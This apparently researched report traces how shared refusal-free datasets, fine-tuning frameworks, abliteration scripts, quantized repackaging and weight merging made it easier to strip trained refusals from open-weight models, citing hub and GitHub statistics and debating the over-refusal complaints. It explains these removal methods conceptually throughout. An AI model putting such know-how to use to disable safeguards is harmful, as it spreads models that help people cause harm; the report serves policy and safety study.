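# How Shared Tools, Tutorials and Ready-Made Uncensored Models Lowered the Skill Needed to Remove AI Safeguards

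## What safeguard removal is and which skills it once required

Safeguard removal means altering a language model so that it answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. It mostly concerns open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn a prompt into a reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, stresses that releasing weights is irreversible. A website can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and change them.

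The same review offers some reassurance that "many users will not have the skill or incentive" to remove the safeguards. On this view, lack of skill provides some protection. How much depends on what removal involves and how much of that work a person still has to do.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how people undo it

After its first and largest round of training, a language model continues the text it is given and rarely refuses anything. Developers then teach it to refuse, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly, including refusals of harmful requests. The model's weights then encode this tendency to refuse along with everything else it has learned.

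Commercial services add filters, which are separate programs that inspect prompts and replies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both describe such filters as trivial to disable on an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model decides which other programs run with it. Trained refusal takes work to remove. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of altered models and the applications built on them, therefore uses "uncensoring" only for the removal of trained refusal.

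Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen, usually small, set of examples. It is the ordinary way to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, and it can also train refusal away. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns becomes W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, W holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A with r = 2 hold 49,152 in total. For GPT-3 as a whole, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Memory use during training fell only to about a third, because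 the frozen weights still have to be loaded. According to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), freezing the weights also helps the model retain more of what it learned in earlier training.

Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. Researchers found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal activity, and that editing the weights can stop the model from expressing that direction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes this as cheaper than fine-tuning. But according to a 2026 article from CTC at West Point, the counter-terrorism research centre at the US military academy, abliterated models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and the outcome is uncertain for the very largest models.

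Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. It needs no elaborate training data, and if one of the source models has stopped refusing, the merged model may not refuse either. Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the file fits on smaller hardware. Storing eight billion parameters at 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks the file from 16 gigabytes to 4, with some loss of accuracy.

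People exchange these files through model hubs, websites that host models much as software registries host code. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) counted more than 60,000 models in 2022 on Hugging Face, the largest hub, about fifty times as many as on the next largest. Lin and colleagues report that it held 700,000 language models by June 2024. Most have nothing to do with safeguard removal, though 10a Labs found several thousand original uncensored models among those published from January 2024 to early March 2026.

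### Why a weight change is not a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards would normally block. The user may wrap the request in a role-play, write it in a cipher or a rarely used language, or split it into innocent-looking pieces. The jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses plain requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, contrasts this with permanently changing the weights, after which the model answers plain requests from anyone who loads the file.

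Sokhansanj also holds that jailbreaks take expertise to craft whereas uncensored models do not demand it of their users. That comparison is a little unfair to the jailbreak, since people copy prompts from one another too. The more solid difference is how long the copied thing lasts. A company that runs its own model can train it to resist a known prompt, and then everyone who relied on that prompt has to find another. No developer can reach into a downloaded file and restore the refusals. (A jailbreak against a downloaded model keeps working for the same reason, but the user has to apply it to every request.)

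The distinction also doesn't correspond exactly to the one between open and closed models. Jailbreaks work against both, as Casper and colleagues point out. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's own servers, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that way for less than 20 cents. But the company keeps the altered weights, so it can monitor their use or shut them off, and the customer can't share them.

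### The seven tasks

Turning a published model into a working chatbot that seldom refuses involves seven tasks: choosing a model, obtaining data or a method, altering the weights, checking the result, converting the file, running it, and giving it an interface. Studies of ordinary model development are the best guide to the skill each task once required, because people who removed safeguards used much the same hubs and software. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, all of whom described their own deep-learning skill as intermediate or expert.

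Even for them, choosing a model was awkward. They had to match its size to their hardware, read its licence and guess whether its description was accurate. Ten of the 12 complained of missing details, nine complained that performance differed from the publisher's claims, and most relied on popularity as a sign of quality. Anyone who wanted an uncensored model also had to check whether the candidate had safeguards. Lin and colleagues note that Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral, came without any moderation mechanism. A person who started with it still had to build a chat model but didn't have to remove any refusals.

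Obtaining data meant assembling examples for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues distinguish collections of harmful material from collections of ordinary conversations with the refusals removed. Both require a sense of what a model will learn from examples, which is not obvious to a beginner. Abliteration needs a method more than a training set, so a person had to follow research on how language models work internally.

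Altering the weights was the task closest to machine-learning engineering. Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, sorted 8,593 posts about language models on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. People got stuck on training frameworks, clashing software versions and graphics processors that ran out of memory. About 79 percent of the posts had no resolution. For questions about Llama models and graphics processors, the share was 85 percent, and the median wait for a resolution was almost 56 hours. The posts cover language-model work in general, and some askers surely solved their problem without reporting it, so the figures are better evidence of where people struggled than of how many gave up.

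10a Labs goes further, stating that uncensoring a model required working knowledge of its internals until an automated tool appeared in November 2025. This seems too simple, because three months earlier Lin and colleagues had already described the making of uncensored models as often automated, with scripts available on the hosting platforms. The claim holds only for people who started without such a script.

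Checking the result means finding out whether the model still refuses requests and how well it still performs in general. Refusals are easy to miscount. The CTC at West Point article reports a pilot test of 27 models on terrorism-related requests, in which 15 percent of responses opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A checker who searched only for apologetic phrases would have counted those as refusals. Measuring performance requires testing the model's general ability and comparing it with the original model.

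To convert the file, a person had to know which format and level of precision a given machine could handle. Only one of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed described using quantized models, and another wished for software that would produce the different formats automatically. In 10a Labs' view, conversion makes a "published" model "deployable", since application developers seldom build on an unconverted one.

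Sokhansanj observes that running the model through Hugging Face's programming library can take some technical sophistication. Simpler programs for home computers later offered another route. One of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees said that models had grown too large for most teams with few resources to run. Building an interface relied more on ordinary web programming than on machine learning. The interface determines who can use the model. 10a Labs found 110 projects that refer to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical background can write to bots that run uncensored models.

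### Five positions

The skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and technical work a person must supply, therefore depends on how many of the seven tasks that person faces. This report defines five positions. An engineer working alone does all seven tasks. The follower of a shared recipe uses somebody else's data, code or written steps, but must understand enough to fix what goes wrong. The user of an automated tool picks a model and lets software alter it. A downloader takes a model that somebody else has altered, and the customer of a hosted service sends messages to an altered model running on somebody else's computers.

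| Task | Engineer alone | Recipe follower | Tool user | Downloader | Service customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | self | self or recipe | self | self, among altered models | service |
| Data or method | self | recipe | tool | uploader | service |
| Altering the weights | self | self, with guidance | tool | uploader | service |
| Checking the result | self | self | self or tool | uploader, if anyone | service |
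| Converting the file | self | self | self or others | uploader or others | service |
| Running the model | self | self | self | self, with ready-made software | service |
| Interface | self | self | self or ready-made software | ready-made software | service |

People move between the columns, and those who supply modified models also divide the work. 10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove safeguards, from redistributors, who convert and re-upload the results. It found that only 24 percent of producers also redistributed models, so a producer can leave the conversion to strangers.

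### Skill, money and hardware

A drop in one of these requirements is easily mistaken for a drop in another. Low-rank adaptation lowers what Hu and colleagues called the "hardware barrier", but needing fewer graphics processors doesn't help a person who cannot prepare training examples. Renting a processor removes the need to own one, but it takes money and just as much skill. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under 200 dollars in 2024. Somebody who had never trained a model could have spent the same amount and ended up with nothing usable.

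Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to adapt and run that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The CTC at West Point article gives less weight to size. It calls the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, a "logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer, but other people can use it without the hardware as soon as one operator with enough machines offers access.

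### One removal, many users

A simple calculation shows how sharing affects the skill barrier. Suppose that removing a model's safeguards takes effort F, downloading and starting an altered copy takes effort d, and N people want a copy. If each person removes the safeguards separately, the total effort is N × F. If one person removes them and uploads the result, the total is F + N × d.

Suppose F is 40 hours, d is half an hour and N is 1,000, all invented numbers. Working alone, the thousand people spend 40,000 hours. With one shared upload they spend 40 + 500 = 540 hours, or about 32 minutes each. One person still does the 40 hours of skilled work, but the other 999 don't need the skill. Jiang and colleagues describe model hubs in similar terms, as spreading development costs over many projects, and Tse and colleagues make the corresponding point about safeguards, that a single modified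 copy can reach many users when passed on. Sharing therefore makes it less reassuring that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users could not remove a safeguard themselves, since most of them only need to spend d on getting a modified copy.

Automated tools reduce F, the skilled work of altering a model, while easier downloads reduce d, the time each user spends getting it. If a tool cuts F from 40 hours to one, the total for a thousand people who share an upload falls from 540 hours to 501, which they would hardly notice. Halving d would save them 250 hours. The tool matters more when there are many models to alter, because someone has to do the skilled work again for each new release. For 200 models, that work drops from 8,000 hours to 200. Automation would therefore probably lead mainly to more producers and a wider choice of altered models.

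The calculation is crude in at least two ways. It treats all hours alike, but F would include months of study for a person who cannot program, so it probably understates the time that sharing saves. It also assumes that the upload works. If every downloader has to spend two more hours testing whether the model works as described, the shared total rises to 2,540 hours. That is still about a sixteenth of 40,000, but nearly all of it is now checking and downloading, and checking takes some judgement. For a model too large for a home computer, d includes access to a room full of machines, so a shared file alone helps very few people. A hosted service helps more of them, because its operator pays for the machines and the customer needs only an account.

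## 2022 to 2023: shared training data and fine-tuning frameworks

The earliest open-weight models that hobbyists could use had no safeguards to remove. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, going by the dates in its retrospective *EleutherAI* (2022), and a larger 20-billion-parameter model in 2022. These were base models, which have gone through only the first round of training. They rarely refused requests but often failed to answer them.

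Lin and colleagues nevertheless count GPT-J as uncensored, because their definition includes any model without safeguards, and they cite reports that WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on criminal forums, ran on it. They date the first 36 uncensored models on Hugging Face to 2 March 2022, but that date is a poor guide to when the models appeared. According to Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints* documentation, the site assigns it to every repository that existed before it began storing creation dates.

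*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) defended the release of its 20-billion-parameter model. Its developers expected access to help ethics and safety researchers, and they thought that governments and companies rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual". They acknowledged that running the model took two high-end gaming graphics cards and that fine-tuning it took significantly more computing power. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, whose smallest version had 7 billion parameters, and pointed out that smaller models were easier to retrain and fine-tune.

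### How hobbyist chatbots came to refuse

People soon turned LLaMA into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers. Writing thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many developers had a commercial model write them, or used conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online. Some of those conversations contained refusals, which the new models learned to imitate. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on more ChatGPT output gave less toxic replies, because they learned to decline much as ChatGPT did. The additional training didn't make them more knowledgeable, and a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factual questions fell from 20 to 15.

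Other hobbyist models were trained on general instructions that included few refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that several popular ones answered harmful requests. To test how much data it took to change this, the researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA and Falcon, another open-weight model, on the mixture. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 percent of the total, made the models substantially safer without making them much less capable. A small part of the training data therefore largely determined whether models of this kind refused harmful requests, and anyone who left it out could expect a model that seldom refused.

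### The first deliberately uncensored releases

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was among the first to leave refusals out of training data on purpose. In 2023 he released an uncensored version of WizardLM, an instruction-following model built on LLaMA, and then a series called Dolphin. The WizardLM project started again from base LLaMA, which had no trained refusals, and used instruction data without them, so it didn't remove anything from a finished model. This was ordinary chatbot training with a different dataset, and it required no knowledge of which parts of a model produce refusals.

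Hartford published several reasons in May 2023, which 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* quotes. One was that a model on Hartford's own computer should do what its owner wants, like a toaster or a knife: "I want an answer, I do not want it arguing with me." Another was that ChatGPT's alignment, meaning the values instilled in training, reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias. Hartford argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model, and saw no reason why the one correct alignment, if it existed, should be OpenAI's. Hartford told 404 Media that alignment should be left to whoever runs a service, not "baked into" the model.

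Evidence supports the complaint about refusals. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) tested Llama 2 on non-toxic prompts and found that its safety responses reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. These findings support reducing mistaken refusals, but they don't justify removing refusals altogether, and a moderate amount of safety data already avoided much of the problem.

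The objection to one company's values seems stronger to the extent that hobbyist models absorbed OpenAI's habits from its chatbot's output, often without their makers choosing them. People were still raising it in May 2026, when the developer of an automated removal tool complained in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Hartford's remedy works best for a Catholic charity or a family-planning clinic that runs a public chatbot and wants to add its own rules. Someone who downloads the model for private use has no such provider and can skip that step. The comparison with household tools also leaves open what to do about harm to other people. Society mostly punishes arsonists and doesn't restrict lighters, so the disagreement is over whether to treat a capable language model the same way.

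In July 2023 the *New York Times* reported on chatbots from independent programmers. The First Amendment Coalition's summary of the report mentions fears about child sexual abuse material, hate and lies, and a warning from the psychologist Gary Marcus that such chatbots could produce huge numbers of false stories.

On 30 August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source developers. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" as useful work, alongside making models run on low-powered machines. The firm paid for the computing power behind Dolphin. When 404 Media asked one of the Dolphin models dangerous questions, the model first gave a warning or an objection, then complied when the reporter pressed, so even a deliberately uncensored model could retain some caution.

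### What frameworks, notebooks and training services took over

Hartford had professional software experience. Many people who followed had less, and they relied on three kinds of general-purpose tools built by other developers. A fine-tuning framework is software that loads a model, feeds it the training examples, manages memory and saves the result. A hosted notebook is a web page of prewritten code that runs on the provider's computers. With an automatic training service, the customer picks a model and a dataset, and the provider's software does the training.

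All three mainly handled the third of the seven tasks, altering the weights. Frameworks packaged techniques that would otherwise have taken a specialist to implement. One of these was QLoRA, which combines low-rank adaptation with quantization. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reports that QLoRA cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Notebooks removed much of the installation work and the need to buy a graphics card, but beginners still had to deal with a page of code and its error messages. Training services hid the code as well. Hugging Face's AutoTrain, which Lin and colleagues describe, lets people create new models from the models and datasets already on the site.

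Users of these frameworks still had to decide what the model should learn, choose a starting model, find or build the training data, and check whether the result was any good. A framework treats a refusal like any other text, so it can train a model to refuse as easily as to comply. Users mostly relied on other software to convert the model file, run it and build an interface.

The products existed because many people wanted to customise models for ordinary reasons. Chan and colleagues mention minority languages that no large developer would serve, and academic research that depends on fine-tuning. GitHub (2024) listed training and fine-tuning tools among the applications to a funding programme for open-source AI. In December 2023, *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) described Andreessen Horowitz's second round of grants, which focused partly on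 tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models. A current example is Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a hosted training service whose early grants went to a Stanford class on personal writing styles and a laboratory working on chemistry models, among others. Restricting such products would therefore mostly affect people with no interest in removing safeguards.

Ordinary users who customised models also tended to start from the same few. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 percent of all fine-tuned models. A framework that supported a few popular model families could therefore serve most users, and one person's setup had a fair chance of working with the next person's model.

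Fine-tuning still took effort. Alam and colleagues documented many unanswered questions about it on Stack Overflow. Looking at models published from January 2024 on, 10a Labs found that people who removed safeguards by fine-tuning on data without refusals published 2.1 models each on average, and that 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning methods stopped after one. These figures don't show whether most people stopped because they found the task tiresome or because they had made the one model they wanted.

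### What the model descriptions show

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people used these products. They used software to trace links between models and datasets on Hugging Face, then read uploaders' descriptions of their methods. Of the uncensored models they identified, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning.

Only 562 of those descriptions state which type of training the developer used. Developers trained 12 of these models from scratch, fully fine-tuned 27, and used methods that adjust a small part of the model for the other 523, or 93 percent. Of those 523, 358 used low-rank adaptation and another 134 used QLoRA. Lin and colleagues say full training is rare because it takes more time and money.

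The descriptions of 451 models, or 28 percent of the 1,620, mention publicly available tools such as Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory. This is a minimum, because model makers don't have to credit the software they use. It is also weak evidence of how skilled the users were, since experts use frameworks too.

Lin and colleagues also identified 559 uncensored datasets. In 161 of them, somebody had removed refusals and other expressions of ethical caution, and the other 398 contain harmful content. A classifier labelled the datasets, and about 91 percent of its labels matched the researchers' own on a hand-labelled test sample. 10a Labs counted only 178 "malicious" datasets, but it used a different search method and definition, so the two totals don't show a decline.

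637 of the models list their training data. They name 719 datasets, and each dataset went into an average of 5.15 uncensored models. That average covers ordinary collections on programming or medicine as well as uncensored data. If it refers only to these 637 models, there were about 3,700 pairings of a model with a dataset. Since 358 of the models used a single dataset, the other 279 must have used an average of about 12 each, and one used 47. A minority of developers who mixed many datasets therefore account for most of these pairings. The most popular dataset, a collection of conversations from which its makers had deliberately removed cautious material, went into 87 models.

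### Why a dataset saves more skill than a script

Software was reused far more than datasets. A handful of frameworks were used for at least 451 models, while the average dataset was used for about five. But these counts don't measure how much each use reduced the skill needed.

A training script saves its user from writing code, but the user still has to install it, match it to a model and a graphics card, and repair it when a library it depends on changes. By the end of 2023, several frameworks did much the same job, so losing any one of them would have been a minor inconvenience. Even a script that works perfectly, if given the wrong examples, produces a model that still refuses or one that answers everything badly.

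The maker of a shared dataset has already decided which conversations to drop and what a good answer looks like, so the next person can benefit from those decisions without having to understand them. Because the dataset is only text, it also works with other frameworks and later base models. Earlier models trained on the same data give some idea of what to expect, which helps a little with checking a new one. Many companies had ordinary reasons to build a fine-tuning framework, but far fewer had a reason to prepare conversations without refusals.

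Of the 161 datasets with refusals removed, 36 have descriptions saying that their makers filtered an existing collection, and 53 combined datasets that somebody had already filtered. The origin of the rest is unknown. Lin and colleagues found eight filtering scripts, used for only 12 datasets. The scripts searched for typical refusal phrases, a crude method that will miss unusual wording, but it shows that preparing the data wasn't always difficult. Uncensored models generated another 11 datasets of harmful content, so people could use an existing uncensored model to produce examples for training a new one.

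*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) recounts how academic researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could cheaply undo the safety training of leading developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, while largely preserving their capabilities. One team found that even harmless, commonly used datasets could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Abliteration, a later method, needs no fine-tuning dataset. Nearly all the skill it requires goes into writing the script, which other people can then reuse. Lin and colleagues found 180 abliterated models whose descriptions pointed to just six scripts.

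## 2023 to 2025: repackaged models that run on a home computer

In early 2023, anyone who downloaded another person's uncensored model still had to get it running. Meta's software for LLaMA was written for Nvidia graphics processors, and one powerful enough cost about $1,600. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on the processor and memory of an ordinary computer.

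*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) explains why home computers could run these models. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read billions of weights from memory. On a home machine this reading often takes longer than the calculations, so slow arithmetic matters less than one might expect. Quantization shrinks the weights, so they take up less memory and less time to read.

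### From published weights to a single command

Llama.cpp adopted a format called GGUF, which stores a model's weights and the information needed to interpret them in one file. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a computer without enough graphics memory for a model in this format can hold part of it in main memory instead, though the model then runs more slowly.

Each new model family needs its own code before llama.cpp can run it. Lee and colleagues reviewed 7,681 accepted changes to the program and found that it supported 104 families by March 2026. Across the 69 families with at least five changes, the median number made by the model's own developer was zero. Llama.cpp's core team made about a third of these changes, and people with no known affiliation made another 30 percent. Adding a model family still takes expertise, but once a small group has done it, everyone can use the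 result.

Two programs that rely on llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, hid most of the remaining technical work from users. LM Studio is a desktop application with a graphical interface. Ollama added a registry, an online catalogue from which a single command downloads and starts a model. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes the models Ollama supplies as quantized versions of the originals. It also mentions several graphical front ends and an interface through which other software can send prompts to the model. Developers can therefore build a chatbot into an application without handling the weights. Nearly nine million developers used Ollama in July 2026, three years after its launch, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*.

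If an uncensored model was in the registry, the user no longer had to convert the file and could run the model by typing one line. The user also didn't have to choose a level of precision. That choice can be difficult because llama.cpp offers more than a dozen quantized formats, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the usual advice on choosing between them as mostly anecdotal.

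### The memory arithmetic

An eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would take 4 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits per weight. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a scale with each block. The program multiplies the block's 4-bit integers by this scale to recover approximate weights. If the scale takes 16 bits, each block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, and the whole model takes 4.5 gigabytes. Kurt measured Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of this size, at 16.1 gigabytes in 16-bit form and 4.9 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format that keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

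File size determines which computers can run the model. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold the smaller file, with a little left for the conversation and the operating system. The larger file would nearly fill a 16-gigabyte graphics card, and it fits only because manufacturers count memory in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than the decimal ones used here for files. Even at 4.5 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 39 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have.

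Compression reduces a model's quality modestly. Even the smallest 3-bit version that Kurt tested averaged 65.5 on five benchmarks, against 69.5 for the 16-bit original, though its score on mathematics word problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3. Compression also does not bring the refusals back. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 uncensored models, and the second most compliant was a 5-bit version.

People who run models themselves mostly use such files. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers, found that 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the quantization levels it observed and 16-bit formats 19 percent. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Uncensored models can run on the same machines. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the most common size among 8,608 repositories was 8.1 billion parameters, and that 53.5 percent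 of the repositories contained GGUF files.

### Who makes the copies

10a Labs used an AI model to sort Hugging Face repositories and counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per original. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average drops to about 1.9.

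At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models and at least 1,011 redistributed them, with little overlap between the two groups. Of the producers, 61 percent published only one uncensored model. Redistribution was far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, and the rest averaged about four each. Control may be even more concentrated, because the third-largest account describes itself as part of the same team as the largest, and together they made 40 percent of the copies.

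This is probably largely because converting a model takes the same steps whether or not it refuses requests, so somebody who has automated them can process thousands of models without studying any. One of the three big accounts selects models whose descriptions contain words associated with uncensoring. Another has released more than 26,000 models, and the uncensored ones are incidental. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinated with producers, whose repositories were public anyway.

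The largest redistributor also converts models on request. Its public request system has gathered roughly 3,000 discussions, and the conversion is partly automated. A person who finds an uncensored model that no home program can load can ask for a version that works. This reduces the fifth of the seven tasks, which had puzzled even some engineers, to sending a message and waiting. The copies are stored in separate accounts, so they can remain available if the producer or the site removes the original.

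People also repackage ordinary models this way, so uncensored models benefited from conversion work that would have happened without them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found people running short of memory and sharing quantized copies of ordinary models to get round the problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

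*Uncensored AI in the Wild* probably understates quantized copies' share of downloads. It reports that they made up 47.5 percent of repositories but received only 10.1 percent of tracked downloads, which seems to suggest that they mattered less than their number implies. That share is hard to reconcile with the 21.5 percent of tracked downloads that the same study credits to the account 10a Labs ranks as the largest redistributor. Both figures can be true only if more than half of that account's downloads went to repositories the study did not recognise as quantized. The study could easily have misclassified quantized models, because it inferred precision from names and tags and treated unlabelled models as full precision.

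### Why applications multiplied in 2025

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. They range from general chatbots to hacking tools. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the automated removal tool that caused a surge in new uncensored models appeared in November.

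10a Labs infers from this that applications depend more on how easily developers can install a model than on how many models exist. It links the growth to the maturing of Ollama's registry. The descriptions of 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

The order of events rules out the November tool as the start of the rise in applications, but it doesn't rule out a growing supply of models in general. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, releases of uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, before the increase in applications. Developers might well take six months or more to notice new models and build something with them. Still, a shortage of models probably never held them back, since a few model families serve so many of the applications.

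There is little evidence that Ollama helped determine when applications took off. The program launched in 2023, about two years earlier, and 10a Labs doesn't measure what changed in the registry in mid-2025. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial independent check, using a year of daily internet scans for Ollama servers open to the public. The number of servers rose from 10,473 in mid-February 2025 to 16,821 in late April, fell to about 11,500 by July, and recovered to 16,059 by February 2026. It was therefore falling at about the time the growth in applications reportedly accelerated.

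These servers are an imperfect proxy for home use. A standard home installation can't be reached from outside, many of the servers found in the scans belong to cloud and hosting companies, and some owners may have closed off their servers but kept using Ollama. The scans don't refute 10a Labs's claim, but they show no sign of a lasting jump in Ollama's use that summer.

Better base models are a serious rival explanation. A developer who had found a small local model too weak for a project in 2024 might have found one good enough a year later. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that cumulative downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025, with Alibaba's Qwen the most used family. By 10a Labs' count, the share of new uncensored models that were of Chinese origin also rose, from 1 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025.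 *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported that the number of uncensored models tended to jump after major base-model releases, though it didn't measure what developers built with them.

Local AI was also growing in general. Longpre and colleagues put quantized models at 1.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2023, 3.8 percent in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025. AI software as a whole grew more slowly. The counts in GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* add up to about 50 percent more repositories in 2025 than a year before in the three languages most used for AI projects. If uncensored applications had grown at that rate, they would have gone from 30 a month in mid-2024 to roughly 55 by late 2025. The actual number was about three times as high, so general enthusiasm for AI explains only part of the rise. The growth in quantized downloads is much closer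 to the actual rise and may explain a good deal more of it.

Coding assistants probably contributed too. heise online's *GitHub* reported in October 2025 that almost 80 percent of new GitHub users tried the site's AI coding assistant in their first week. By 2025, a person who couldn't have written a chatbot's interface in 2023 could have an assistant generate most of it, whichever model the chatbot used.

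The totals themselves are uncertain because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and 10a Labs could find only projects that were still online when it looked. If people delete abandoned projects, more of those from mid-2024 will have disappeared than of those from late 2025, which makes the growth look steeper than it was. 10a Labs doesn't report what share of all new applications that use Ollama run uncensored models, which would be a better test of the explanations. If that share stayed flat while the total rose, the growth of local AI would be enough to explain the increase.

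### Why so many developers chose Dolphin

The evidence is stronger that ease of installation explains which models developers chose. Dolphin, the series Eric Hartford began in 2023, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its presence in Ollama's registry, where a developer can add it with one command, and only secondarily to the number of models Hartford published. By comparison, models from the producer whose 192 originals were copied some 1,800 times on Hugging Face power only 109 applications. The spread of local AI and coding assistants cannot explain the gap, since both would have helped the two producers alike.

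Dolphin had other advantages, though. It had existed since 2023 and had venture capital and press coverage, so developers may have picked it because they already knew the name. The ranking also reverses when measured by stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. The 109 applications had 4,264 stars between them, more than those built on any other identified model family and over a third of the total for all 1,643. One-command installation may matter most to people trying out an idea over a weekend, and less to the developers of the projects that attract the most attention.

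## 2023 to 2025: merged models that inherit missing safeguards

People can make a new model with little computing power by converting an existing one to another format or by merging the weights of two or more models. Conversion leaves a model's behaviour almost unchanged, but merging can change it a great deal. A hobbyist who liked one model's reasoning and another's willingness to answer could try to get both by merging them.

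### Averaging two models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If models A and B share an architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions, every weight in A has a counterpart in B. The merged model is then

merged = α × A + (1 − α) × B

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share. With more than two models, the maker gives each one a share, and the shares add up to 1.

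Merging usually works only if the parent models descend from the same base model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so two fine-tuned versions of one base stay close together, and averaging their weights tends to produce a working model. Averaging two models trained separately from scratch can produce one that outputs nonsense, even if they have the same architecture and size.

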